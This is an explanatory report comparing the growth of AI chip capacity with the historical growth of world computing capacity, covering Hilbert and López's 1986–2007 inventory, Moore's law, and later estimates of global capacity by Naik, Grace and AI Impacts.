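# AI Compute Growth Compared with the Historical Growth of World Computing Capacity

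## What is being counted and how growth is compared

AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the capacity of AI chips from all the major designers has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. This yearly multiple is called a growth factor, and a factor of 3.3 equals growth of 230% a year. Epoch AI estimates a growth factor of about 2.3 since 2019 for chips from Nvidia, the largest designer.

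This report compares the growth of AI compute with two older growth rates. The first is for the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers, meaning PCs, servers, phones, games consoles and other machines whose users decide what they do. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, found that this capacity grew by 61% a year between 1986 and 2007, a growth factor of about 1.6. The second is Moore's law, the long rise in the number of transistors on a chip, which works out at about 41% a year, or a factor of 1.41.

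The apparent break between AI compute and the history of computing rests on growth figures that describe different quantities. The 3.3 comes from chip sales, while the 2.3 describes one company's chips after allowing for breakdowns. The 1.61 covers machines from pocket calculators to supercomputers, and the 1.41 describes a single chip rather than a stock of chips.

### Stock and additions

The compute stock is the total capacity, in operations per second, of all chips installed at a given moment. Additions are the capacity that joins the stock over a period, such as the capacity of the chips sold in a quarter. This year's stock is last year's stock plus the year's additions, minus the capacity of the chips that owners retired during the year.

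If additions grow by the same factor every year for long enough, the stock grows by that factor too, because the sum of past additions is then a scaled-up copy of the sum a year earlier. With a growth factor *g* and no retirements, the latest year's additions make up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock. That share is 70% at 3.3x a year and 38% at 1.61x. At 3.3x, the last two years together account for 91%. Most of a fast-growing stock is therefore recent, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database whose records begin in 2022, can leave out older chips with little effect on its recent totals.

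When growth is unsteady, a stock and the yearly additions to it grow at different rates. Suppose a stock starts at 100 units and receives 100 more in the first year, 300 in the second and 300 in the third. It reaches 200, then 500, then 800. Additions tripled in the second year and did not grow in the third, but the stock grew 2.5x and then 1.6x. Because the stock includes units from earlier years, its growth rate lags when growth in additions speeds up or slows down.

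AI chips have had this kind of uneven growth. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew at roughly 6x a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge of buying after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and at about 2.5x a year since 2024. The 3.3x figure is an average over a period that includes both rates. Epoch AI presents it as the growth of total available capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the trend line is fitted to the quarterly amounts sold, so 3.3x is strictly the growth rate of additions. It would also be the growth rate of the stock only if growth had been steady. The 2.3x figure for Nvidia, by contrast, is the growth rate of a stock.

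### Doubling times

A growth factor converts to a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a steady rate, by the formula

$$\text{doubling time in months} = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is always 8.32. For AI chips at 3.3x a year, ln 3.3 is 1.194, and the doubling time is 7 months. For general-purpose computers at 1.61x, ln 1.61 is 0.476, which gives 17.5 months. Moore's law runs the other way, from a doubling time of 24 months to a growth factor of 1.41, the square root of 2, whose logarithm is 0.347. Nvidia's 2.3x is a doubling every 10 months.

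The log growth rate, the logarithm at the bottom of the fraction, is also the fairest way to compare how fast two things grow. The rate is 1.194 for AI chips, which grow 3.3x a year, and 0.476 for general-purpose computers, which grew 61% a year. The ratio is about 2.5, so AI chips grow as much in one year as general-purpose computers did in two and a half. Comparing the annual percentages, 230% and 61%, would give a ratio of nearly four because it ignores compounding.

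### Units of computing capacity

The inventory of 1986 to 2007 and the recent counts of AI chips use different units. Hilbert and López used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. Their MIPS figures are scores on Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program made up mostly of whole-number and text operations. In the second part of their article, they acknowledge that the measure favors some designs over others because it depends on a computer's architecture and its input and output speed. They chose it because MIPS scores exist for most machines of the 1980s and 1990s, whereas the makers of SPEC, a rival test suite, revised it so often that its scores cannot be compared across years.

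The usual unit for supercomputers and AI chips is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed in FLOP/s depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less circuitry and memory. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, and the formats common in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A chip therefore has several FLOP/s ratings, and a rating given without its number format is hard to interpret.

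Epoch AI's sales counts avoid this problem by using one number format and one reference chip, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert sales of a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, as listed on its specification sheet, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, so the database lists 147,645 of them as 46,554 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on the work it does.

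MIPS cannot be converted exactly to H100-equivalents. A Dhrystone score is the measured speed of a processor running a mixed sequence of instructions, while an H100 rating is the maximum speed on a specification sheet for one kind of arithmetic on low-precision numbers, with thousands of operations running at once. Neither rating predicts how fast a chip would run the other workload. Hilbert and López converted FLOP/s into MIPS for supercomputers and graphics chips so they could calculate a total, but any such conversion rate is a convention.

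This problem affects growth rates less than levels. If one MIPS were always worth the same number of 8-bit operations, the conversion rate would cancel out when dividing one year's capacity by the previous year's. It does not cancel out if it changes over time, as it does when chips gain speed by using shorter numbers. The choice of measure can greatly affect the growth rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put one year's growth in 8-bit capacity at 2.6x. An index of how well the same kind of hardware runs AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, showed capacity growing 4.6x.

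### From graphics chips to AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip built or sold mainly for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data center GPUs, along with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were first made to draw images on screens. Drawing an image requires repeating the same small calculation for many pixels, so designers gave these chips many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few fast, versatile ones. This design also suits neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. In 2012, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Nvidia went on to design data center chips around the arithmetic of neural networks, including the H100, which has no display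 output.

Hilbert and López counted graphics chips as application-specific computers, together with signal processors and the microcontrollers inside cars and microwave ovens. The capacity of that group grew by 86% a year. AI chips descend from graphics chips, so their growth is better compared with this rate than with the 61%, which is for a category that excludes graphics chips.

### What Moore's law covers

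Bown (2023), in *Acceleration Is Not All You Need*, gives the standard version of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a circuit doubles every two years. Transistors are the tiny on-off switches that make up a chip's circuits. Looser versions of the law are common. Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, took the inventory's first published growth rate for the world's computing capacity, 58% a year, and called it approximately the rate of Moore's law, "a doubling every 18 months". Growth of 58% a year does mean doubling about every 18 months, but the world's computing capacity can grow at a different rate from the number of transistors on a chip.

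Total computing capacity can grow faster than Moore's law because the number of chips also grows. Hilbert and López compute capacity as the number of devices times the performance of each, so its growth factor is roughly the growth factor of the device count times that of performance per device. Moore's law bears only indirectly on performance, since doubling the transistors doesn't necessarily double the speed, and it doesn't cover how many chips factories make. If performance per device had grown at 1.41x a year between 1986 and 2007, the number of general-purpose devices would have needed to grow by only 14% a year for total capacity to grow at 1.61x. Over 21 years, that is about fifteen times as many devices, which is plausible for the decades in which PCs and mobile phones spread around the world.

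A stock of computing capacity can therefore outgrow Moore's law for decades without any change in the pace of chip technology. Growth above 1.41x a year is unremarkable in itself for AI chips, but the size of the margin and the source of the additional chips need explaining.

### Capacity installed and capacity in use

All of these estimates measure computing capacity rather than actual use. Hilbert and López multiplied the installed capacity of general-purpose computers by the time people reported using them, and found that capacity in use was only 6 to 9% of the total over the two decades. Even this overstates actual use, because a computer seldom runs at full capacity while someone is using it. But the low share barely affects the growth rate. If it had risen steadily from 6% to 9% over the whole period, capacity in use would have grown about 1.64x a year instead of 1.61x.

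The first gap for AI chips is between sale and operation. Epoch AI's sales database aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not a data center has switched them on. To estimate Nvidia's stock, Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running in a data center three months after it is sold. When a stock grows 2.5x a year, the stock of three months ago is about 80% of today's, so this delay would leave about a fifth of the capacity sold not yet running. A constant delay lowers the amount of capacity in operation but doesn't change its growth rate. When Epoch AI tried delays of one month and six months, growth in Nvidia's stock stayed between 2.3x and 2.4x a year.

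AI chips are probably idle much less of the time than home computers, since they are expensive and sit in data centers whose owners want a return on them. If so, comparing installed capacity understates AI's share of the calculations that the world's computers actually perform.

### New capacity, reallocation and displacement

AI compute can grow through new capacity, when more factories, money or power go into computing as a whole. It can also grow through reallocation, when AI gets a larger share of the factories, budgets, power or machines that already exist. Displacement is reallocation that leaves other users with less computing than they would otherwise have had.

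Suppose the world's factories make 100 identical chips a year, 90 for phones and PCs and 10 for AI, and the next year AI buyers get 33. If the factories have expanded to make 123 chips and phone and PC makers still get 90, the extra 23 are new capacity. If output stays at 100 and AI buyers outbid phone and PC makers, who get 67 chips instead of the 90 they would have had, the 23 are both reallocation and displacement. If output stays at 100 but phone and PC makers would have bought only 67 chips anyway because phone sales had slumped, the 23 are reallocation without displacement, since AI is using production lines that would have been idle.

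AI chip supply grows 3.3x whether AI chips add to other computing capacity or displace some of it, so a count of AI chips cannot show which is happening. That requires evidence about the rest of the market and a judgment about what would have happened there without AI. Prices provide some of this evidence. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 demand for AI chips, which rely on the same memory makers as other electronics, pushed up prices for smartphones, cars and games consoles.

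Real chips are not identical. If each AI chip in the example did ten times as many operations per second as a phone or PC chip, the world's yearly additions would still rise from 190 units of capacity to 397 in the version with displacement. World capacity can therefore grow faster than before even when phone buyers get fewer chips.

### What "exceptional" could mean

Calling the growth of AI compute "exceptional" might mean that it is faster than the growth of all computing. Comparing 3.3x with 1.61x implies this claim, which is the easiest one to satisfy because it compares a single fast-growing type of computing with an average over old and new types.

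A stricter test would compare the growth of AI chips with that of earlier technologies at a similarly early stage, because anything that starts from almost nothing can keep tripling for a few years. Graphics chips are an obvious candidate, since in Hilbert and López's inventory they overtook microcontrollers in the 1990s to become the largest part of the world's computing capacity.

The growth might also be exceptional in its effect on the world total, which depends on AI's share of capacity as well as its growth rate. The total's growth factor is the average of its parts' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. If AI chips make up 1% of the world's capacity and grow 3.3x in a year while everything else grows 1.4x, the total grows 1.42x, only slightly more than everything else. If they make up half, the total grows 2.35x.

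## The inventory of the world's computers, 1986 to 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López spent four years estimating how much information the world's technology could store, communicate and compute. Hilbert was then at the University of Southern California and a United Nations economic commission, and López was at the Open University of Catalonia. They published their first results in the journal *Science* as *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011). The 2012 articles, which give the growth rates of 61% and 86%, use the same inventory with small revisions to the 2007 data. For computing, the inventory covers six families of general-purpose computers and three groups of application-specific chips.

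### From device counts to capacity

The basic calculation multiplies the number of devices of each type by the performance of one device, then adds up the results. The complication is that the machines in use in any year are of different ages, and the older ones are slower. Hilbert and López therefore treated each year's stock as an accumulation of earlier purchases, as they explain in the 2011 article. In symbols, the capacity in year *y* is

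$$C_y = \sum_{k}\sum_{v \le y} N_{k,v,y} \times P_{k,v}$$

where *N* is the number of devices of type *k* that date from year *v* and are still installed in year *y*, and *P* is the performance of one such device.

Suppose people own 60 million PCs: 30 million from this year that run at 100 MIPS each, 20 million from last year at 70 MIPS, and 10 million from the year before that at 50 MIPS. Their total capacity is 4,900 million MIPS. Multiplying all 60 million by the speed of the newest model would give 6,000 million MIPS, which is 22% too high.

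The inventory draws on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computing. *Methodological and Statistical Background* (López and Hilbert, 2012), a 302-page appendix, lists the sources and the assumptions used. The TOP500 list provided data on supercomputers, and test results collected by two enthusiasts, Roy Longbottom and John McCallum, provided the speeds of PCs and larger machines. Sales figures and product specifications from manufacturers provided much of the remaining data.

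Hilbert and López filled in missing years by linear or exponential interpolation, depending on the process. When sources disagreed, they looked for a reasonable middle value. When they had no data for individual countries, they used at least two profiles, one for the developed members of the OECD and one for the rest of the world.

Another way to estimate capacity is to multiply the money spent on computers by the performance each dollar buys. Short, Bohn and Baru did this for company servers in 2011. Hilbert and López conclude that the choice between counting devices and counting dollars usually depends on which records exist.

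### Why the computing figures are less solid

Hilbert and López call the basis of their computing estimates "less solid" than that of their storage and communication estimates. For storage and communication, they had a unit with a theoretical basis, the bit, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948 as the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. They could also correct for better compression. A megabyte of disk space held far more video in 2007 than in 1986 because newer software removed more of the repetition, so they converted every year's figures to the best compression available in 2007.

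Computing has no unit equivalent to Shannon's bit for information, because how much a computer achieves depends on the procedure it follows, and different procedures favor different hardware. Hilbert and López write in the 2011 article that no generally accepted theory provides an ultimate measure of computer performance, and that they had to use millions of instructions per second (MIPS) because of the statistics available.

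Hilbert and López also could not correct for better software. A machine rated at 1 MIPS could do more in 2007 than a machine with the same rating in 1986, because programmers had found faster algorithms. To adjust for this, they needed statistics on which algorithms ran on which devices, and how often, but they found none. The omission could be large, since by their estimate an algorithm that runs twice as fast is equivalent to roughly a year and a half of hardware progress.

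The inventory measures only hardware and leaves out software progress, so it probably understates the growth in what computers could accomplish. Counts of AI chips also leave out software progress, so this omission alone does not make it unfair to compare the two growth rates.

### General-purpose capacity

The capacity of the world's general-purpose computers rose about 21,000-fold in 21 years. The table gives the totals for the four years that Hilbert and López report in detail. The application-specific figures for 1993 and 2000 are the combined totals minus the general-purpose totals.

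| Capacity in MIPS | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹² |
| Application-specific | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Combined | 7.3 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| General-purpose share | 41% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

General-purpose capacity grew 14.7-fold in the seven years from 1986 to 1993. The seventh root of 14.7 is 1.47, so capacity grew by an average of 47% a year. It grew 66-fold between 1993 and 2000, or 82% a year, and 22-fold between 2000 and 2007, or 56% a year. Over the whole 21 years, it grew 21,333-fold, or 61% a year.

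The 61% is thus an average over three periods with rather different growth rates. Growth was fastest when PCs became dominant. In 1986, pocket calculators provided 41% of general-purpose capacity, more than any other kind of machine. By 2000, PCs provided 86%.

### Growth per person and growth in total

The best-known growth figure from the inventory is 58% a year rather than 61%. In the *Science* abstract, general-purpose computing capacity "grew at an annual rate of 58%", but according to the body of the article, this is growth per person.

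Population growth explains the difference, and it can be calculated from the article's storage figures. Hilbert and López estimate that the world stored 2.6 exabytes of information in 1986, or 539 megabytes per person, which implies a population of 4.8 billion. Their figures for 2007, 295 exabytes in total and almost 61 CD-ROMs of 730 megabytes each per person, imply 6.6 billion. Population therefore grew by about 1.5% a year, and dividing 1.61 by 1.015 gives 1.58.

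Over 21 years, this small difference in annual growth compounds to a 21,000-fold rise in total capacity, against a 15,500-fold rise per person. The total is the right figure to compare with AI chips, because AI chip sales are also counted as totals. The same correction raises the annual growth of application-specific capacity from 83% per person to 86% in total.

### The yearly index and its peak in 1998

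The 2011 article also contains a yearly series that is easy to mistake for a growth rate. It divides each year's general-purpose capacity by the sum of the capacities of all earlier years back to 1977:

$$I_t = \frac{C_t}{C_{1977} + C_{1978} + \dots + C_{t-1}}$$

The index was roughly 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and then fell back to about 60%. An index of 60% means the world's computers could carry out 60% as many instructions in one year as they could have in all earlier years combined.

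If capacity has grown by the same factor *g* every year for a long time, the earlier years add up to

$$C_t\left(\frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \frac{1}{g^3} + \dots\right) = \frac{C_t}{g-1}$$

and the index equals *g* − 1, which is the growth rate. With steady growth of 61% a year, the index would also be 61%.

The index lags when growth speeds up, because the sum in its denominator still includes the earlier years of slower growth. Suppose capacity grows by 40% a year for decades and then by 90% a year from then on. The index would be 54% in the first year of faster growth, then 67%, 76% and 82%. When growth slows, the index stays too high for a while. This fits the years after 2000, when the index was around 60% and capacity grew by an average of 56% a year.

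Two successive values of the index are enough to calculate the true growth factor:

$$\frac{C_t}{C_{t-1}} = I_t + \frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}$$

The index peaked in 1998, so its value in 1997 was at most 88%. The fraction on the right is therefore at least 1, and capacity grew by at least 88% in 1998. If the index had been 80% in 1997, for instance, capacity would have grown by 98% in 1998. The world's stock of general-purpose computers may have come close to doubling in its fastest year of growth.

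### More devices, faster devices and a changing mix

Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion…*, separated the growth of each category into the number of devices and their average performance. The actual split differed from a combination of performance gains at the pace of Moore's law and 14% more devices a year, which could also have produced the observed total.

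| Growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose: devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| General-purpose: performance per device | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| General-purpose: capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Application-specific: devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Application-specific: performance per device | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |
| Application-specific: capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |

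The number of general-purpose devices grew about fivefold in 21 years, while their average performance rose more than 4,000-fold. The surge in capacity in the 1990s came entirely from performance, since the number of devices grew slightly more slowly than before. One sentence in Hilbert's article gives 61% and 86% as growth in the number of computers, but its table shows that these figures are growth in capacity.

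Hilbert equates the performance component with Moore's law, but average performance also rises when people switch from weaker kinds of device to stronger ones. If a household replaces a calculator with a PC, the number of devices stays the same and the average performance rises, even if no chip has improved. The decline of the calculator must have pushed up the 49%, which therefore overstates how fast a typical processor improved, though the published figures do not show by how much.

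The mix of computers kept changing after 2000. In 2007, PCs accounted for 66% of general-purpose capacity, games consoles for 25%, mobile phones and handheld organizers for 6%, and servers and mainframes for 3%. Supercomputers accounted for about 0.3%, and calculators had fallen to 0.03%. Games consoles in 2007 had more than five times the capacity of all the world's general-purpose computers in 2000.

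PC capacity grew by about 50% a year between 2000 and 2007, more slowly than general-purpose capacity overall. Without game consoles, general-purpose capacity would have grown by 49 to 53% a year instead of 56%. A new kind of machine can therefore noticeably raise the growth rate of the total stock, even when established machines improve more slowly.

### Graphics chips and the other 97%

Application-specific capacity grew much faster than general-purpose capacity, and its growth rate rose in each period until the capacity was doubling every year. Microcontrollers made up 90% of application-specific capacity in 1986, but by 2007 graphics chips made up 97%.

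Those two shares imply a minimum growth rate for the capacity of graphics chips. In 1986, graphics chips had at most the 10% of capacity that microcontrollers did not, or 4.3 × 10⁷ MIPS, and part of that belonged to signal processors, which convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players. In 2007, graphics chips had about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ MIPS. Their growth must therefore have averaged at least 107% a year, a factor of 2.07, over the 21 years. This is well above the 86% for the whole category, which includes the slower-growing microcontrollers.

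The world's combined computing capacity across both categories grew by about 81% a year, with rates of 63% in the first period, 87% in the second and 95% in the third. General-purpose growth slowed after 2000, but combined growth did not, because graphics chips more than made up for the slowdown.

Hilbert and López counted a PC's main processor as general-purpose, but classed its graphics chip and the signal processor in a mobile phone as application-specific. General-purpose capacity fell to 3% of the total partly because PC graphics chips had become so much faster, on this measure, than main processors.

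The graphics chips that AI accelerators developed from thus belong to the 97% of capacity that the headline figure of 61% excludes, but how to classify the accelerators themselves is less clear. In 2007, a graphics chip mostly drew images on a screen, a fixed task inside another device. A data center GPU runs whatever program its user writes, so it would be a general-purpose computer by Hilbert and López's definition, even though its design comes from the other category.

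This ambiguity is a reason to compare AI chips with both growth rates. The 61% rate is for machines that give users a similar degree of control to AI chips, and the 86% rate is for a category that chips of similar design came to dominate.

### Capacity in use

Based on the hours of use people reported, between 5.8% and 9.1% of general-purpose capacity was in use, depending on the year. Weighting by use changes the ranking of the machines. Servers and mainframes provided 89% of the capacity in use in 1986 and 11% in 2007. Their 2007 share was still well above their 3% of installed capacity because they ran about a third of the time. Supercomputers had 0.3% of installed capacity and 4% of capacity in use.

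Even these figures probably understate the share of the large machines. The method treats an hour of phone use like an hour of supercomputer use, though a phone's processor is mostly idle during that hour while a supercomputer's processors are busy. Hilbert and López could not correct for this because they had no worldwide data on how busy processors were. Shared professional machines therefore did a larger share of the actual computing than their installed capacity suggests. Data centers full of AI chips also belong to this category.

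### How much error the growth rates can absorb

Over a long period, even large errors in the totals have only a modest effect on the growth rate. If the general-purpose total for 2007 were twice the true figure, the true growth rate would be 56% instead of 61%. If it were half, the rate would be 66%.

The growth rates for the seven-year periods are more sensitive to errors in the totals, because the same error is spread over fewer years. The acceleration of the 1990s depends heavily on the total for 1993. If the true total was twice the published one, growth barely accelerated, from 62% a year before 1993 to 65% a year afterwards. The yearly index is some evidence against this, since it stayed around 40% for years and then rose to 88%, but it comes from the same data.

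Interpolation affects estimates for single years most. Suppose a device's capacity is 1 unit in one year and 16 units four years later, with no data in between. Exponential interpolation gives 4 units at the midpoint and linear interpolation gives 8.5, so estimated growth over the first two years is either fourfold or 8.5-fold, although growth over all four years is the same. The exact height and date of the 1998 peak are therefore less reliable than the average growth over two decades.

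Hilbert and López describe the application-specific figures as the least complete part of their inventory. They sampled three prominent groups of chips and left out others, including simple logic circuits, because they mainly wanted to show that application-specific capacity is larger than general-purpose capacity and growing faster. An incomplete sample is enough to show that it is larger, since the missing chips could only add to the total.

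The missing chips may have made up a larger share of the category in 1986 than in 2007, which would make the estimated growth rate too high. If the sample covered only half of the capacity in 1986 and all of it in 2007, capacity grew by 80% a year instead of 86%. If it covered only a tenth in 1986, growth was still 66% a year. Missing devices are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two categories.

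The more serious problem is the conversion of graphics chips' speed from floating-point operations into MIPS. Even if the same conversion rate is used for every year, an error in it would distort the category's growth, because graphics chips went from at most a tenth of application-specific capacity in 1986 to almost all of it in 2007. The error would barely change the category's 1986 total but would change its 2007 total almost proportionally.

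If the conversion overstates the MIPS of graphics chips by a factor of ten, application-specific capacity grew by 68% a year instead of 86%, and general-purpose computers held 21% of the combined total in 2007 instead of 3%. The overstatement would have to be a factor of about 50 for the two categories to have grown equally fast. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that application-specific capacity grew faster, but the figures of 86% and 3% are much less certain.

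### Updates after 2007

Hilbert and López's website lists later updates for storage and telecommunication. Two encyclopedia chapters, which Hilbert describes in *Information & Communication Quantity*, extend the storage and communication estimates to 2014. *Digital Data Divide Database* (Hilbert, 2020) extends the telecommunication capacity estimates to 2017. These updates do not cover computing.

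Other researchers have continued to rely on the original inventory. Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites it on how much of the world's computing capacity is in use. Grace (2016) and AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* both use its 2007 total as the starting point for judging later growth, though *Global computing capacity* acknowledges that the total may be too high.

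## Estimates of the world total since 2007

Nobody appears to have repeated the full inventory for any year after 2007. People have estimated more recent totals by extrapolating the old growth rates, dividing spending on hardware by its price, or using official statistics, which mostly come from China. The results can differ widely. For dates less than two years apart, extrapolation gave a world total of at least 10²² operations per second, and the spending method gave at most 1.5 × 10²¹.

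### Extrapolation from the inventory

In February 2014, Naik estimated that the world's computers could carry out 10²² to 10²⁴ floating-point operations per second if they all ran at full capacity. His figure for their actual use, which he called a guesstimate, was a hundredth of that, or 10²⁰ to 10²². He added that running every computer at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

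Naik started from the inventory's 2007 figure for general-purpose computers, 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. Assuming a doubling every 18 months, he estimated that it would have grown 15- to 50-fold by 2014, to between 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁰. With application-specific chips included, the 2007 total was far higher, at about 2 × 10²⁰. If that total had kept growing at its earlier average of 81% a year, it would have reached 7 × 10²¹ after six years and 1.2 × 10²² after seven. This extrapolation supports the bottom of Naik's range for capacity, but not the top, which is a hundred times higher.

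A misreading may explain the difference. In the passage that contains both ranges, Naik describes the 6.4 × 10¹⁸ as computations actually carried out, but it is installed capacity, which already includes idle machines. Scaling it up to account for idle machines would count them twice. The extrapolated capacity of about 10²² matches the top of Naik's range for computing actually done.

### Spending divided by price

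In March 2016, Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, checked Naik's range against the world's wealth. Hardware then cost about $3 for each billion operations per second. She tripled Naik's figures to allow for two years of growth and found that the hardware would be worth between $10¹⁴ and $10¹⁶. The world's total wealth was about $2.5 × 10¹⁴, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it.

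Grace considered two other explanations. Much of the hardware might have been in large, unusually cheap projects, but her price data already included supercomputers. Titan, a supercomputer built from GPUs and ordinary processors, seemed no cheaper per operation than the GPUs inside it. The wealth figure might have been wrong, but a comparison with world GDP gave roughly the same anomaly. She concluded that the capacity estimate was wrong.

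AI Impacts made the same argument with yearly costs. If hardware lasts three years, a price of $3 for each billion operations per second works out at $1 a year. At that rate, the capacity in Naik's original range would cost $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year, or 13% to 1,300% of world output.

This rules out the top of Naik's range, but the case against the bottom depends on the price. At 30 cents instead of $3, a capacity of 10²² would cost 1.3% of world output a year. That is within the 0.3% to 1.9% that AI Impacts' estimate implies, so the bottom of Naik's range would no longer look absurd.

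AI Impacts based that estimate on market reports and forecasts, which suggested that the world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. The range is wide because the sources disagreed. For 2009, one put the market at $193 billion and another at about $320 billion. At $3 per billion operations per second, the 2015 spending would buy 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. AI Impacts multiplied this by three to include purchases from the two previous years, and got 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

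Multiplying by three assumes that buyers added as much capacity in 2013 and 2014 as in 2015. If additions were growing by 61% a year, three years of purchases would total only twice the latest year's. Assuming faster growth therefore gives a smaller estimate of the stock. Many buyers also pay more than the lowest price, which lowers the estimate further. But some hardware lasts longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen since early 2015, both of which would raise it. AI Impacts judged that the net correction was downward, by less than a factor of four, and cut the low end to 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

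That was below the 2007 total. The world's capacity was unlikely to have shrunk, so AI Impacts raised the low end to the 2007 total, 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The final range for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 1 to 7.5 times the 2007 total. This is growth of 0% to 25% a year over nine years, or 0% to 29% over eight. The 0% comes from raising the low end, not from a measurement.

### The apparent slowdown

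A drop in growth from 81% a year to 25% or less would be a sharp break in the history of computing, and Grace called it another puzzle. AI Impacts suggested that hardware prices might have stopped falling so fast, or that people might have cut spending because extra hardware no longer brought large returns, but it did not choose between these explanations.

The figures show little sign that spending fell. AI Impacts valued the 2007 stock at about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of world output, using a price of $5 per billion instructions per second. At $3, the 2015 stock would be worth between $0.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion, or 0.8% to 5.6% of world output. The slowdown is thus almost entirely due to the slow fall in the price, which on these numbers dropped by only 40% in eight years, or 6% a year.

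Such a small fall is hard to believe, and the two prices are not really comparable because they come from different sources and one is per instruction while the other is per floating-point operation. If performance per dollar had doubled every two years, the price in 2015 would have been about 31 cents. At that price, the same spending would have bought nearly ten times as much capacity, and AI Impacts' range before it raised the low end would imply growth of about 16% to 62% a year. The 62% rate is also the old growth rate of general-purpose computers.

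The 2007 total could also be too high. If the inventory's conversion into instructions per second overstated the capacity of graphics chips tenfold, the total was about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, and growth from 2007 to 2015 was 13% to 58% a year even at the $3 price.

The spending method is therefore too imprecise to show whether growth slowed sharply or only slightly after 2007. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015, and refers readers to a newer estimate for graphics chips and TPUs.

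### Graphics chips and TPUs in early 2023

The newer estimate, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), also divides spending by price, but year by year and for a narrower group of chips. For each year, AI Impacts multiplied the size of the GPU market by performance per dollar, then by the share of that year's chips that still worked. It then added the yearly results to get the total capacity of the stock.

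Consulting firms supplied the market sizes for 2017 to 2022, though their methods are mostly behind paywalls. The performance per dollar came from a trend that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had fitted to a dataset of GPUs. AI Impacts had little more than anecdotes about how long chips last, and assumed an average life of six years, with most chips failing between four and a half and seven and a half years. These inputs gave an estimate of 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

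The low estimate of 1.40 × 10²¹ uses the price trend for machine learning GPUs and an average life of three years, which researchers had observed in a data center. The high estimate of 7.71 × 10²¹ uses the trend for the best-value GPUs and assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works.

TPUs add little to the total. Google reported 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for one data center in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts used this to estimate about 3 × 10¹⁹ for all seven sites with TPUs. The combined total is 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹. As a check, AI Impacts calculated that training Google's language model PaLM used about 0.01% of this capacity for 64 days. That share is plausible, but it would also be plausible if the estimated total were several times too high or too low.

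In December 2024, AI Impacts added a caveat that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably maximums. Programs rarely reach a chip's maximum, so the capacity available in practice was lower.

The 2023 total of 3.98 × 10²¹ is 20 times the 2007 total of about 2 × 10²⁰, which implies growth of 21% a year, or 13% to 26% for the low and high estimates. The 2007 total covers all kinds of computers, while the 2023 total covers only GPUs and TPUs. This matters less than it seems, because graphics chips made up about 94% of the 2007 total. Even if the computers that AI Impacts left out of its 2023 total had together as much capacity as the GPUs, growth would rise only to 26% a year.

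The units are a bigger problem, since the 2023 figure is in peak 32-bit operations per second rather than instructions per second. If the inventory's conversion made the 2007 graphics chips look ten times too fast, growth since then was 37% a year instead of 21%. The ratio of the two totals would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 for capacity to have grown by 61% a year, and by a factor of about 650 for 81%. So growth since 2007 has probably been slower than the inventory's combined rate, but the two totals aren't comparable enough to support a figure as exact as 21%.

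### World totals from a Chinese think tank

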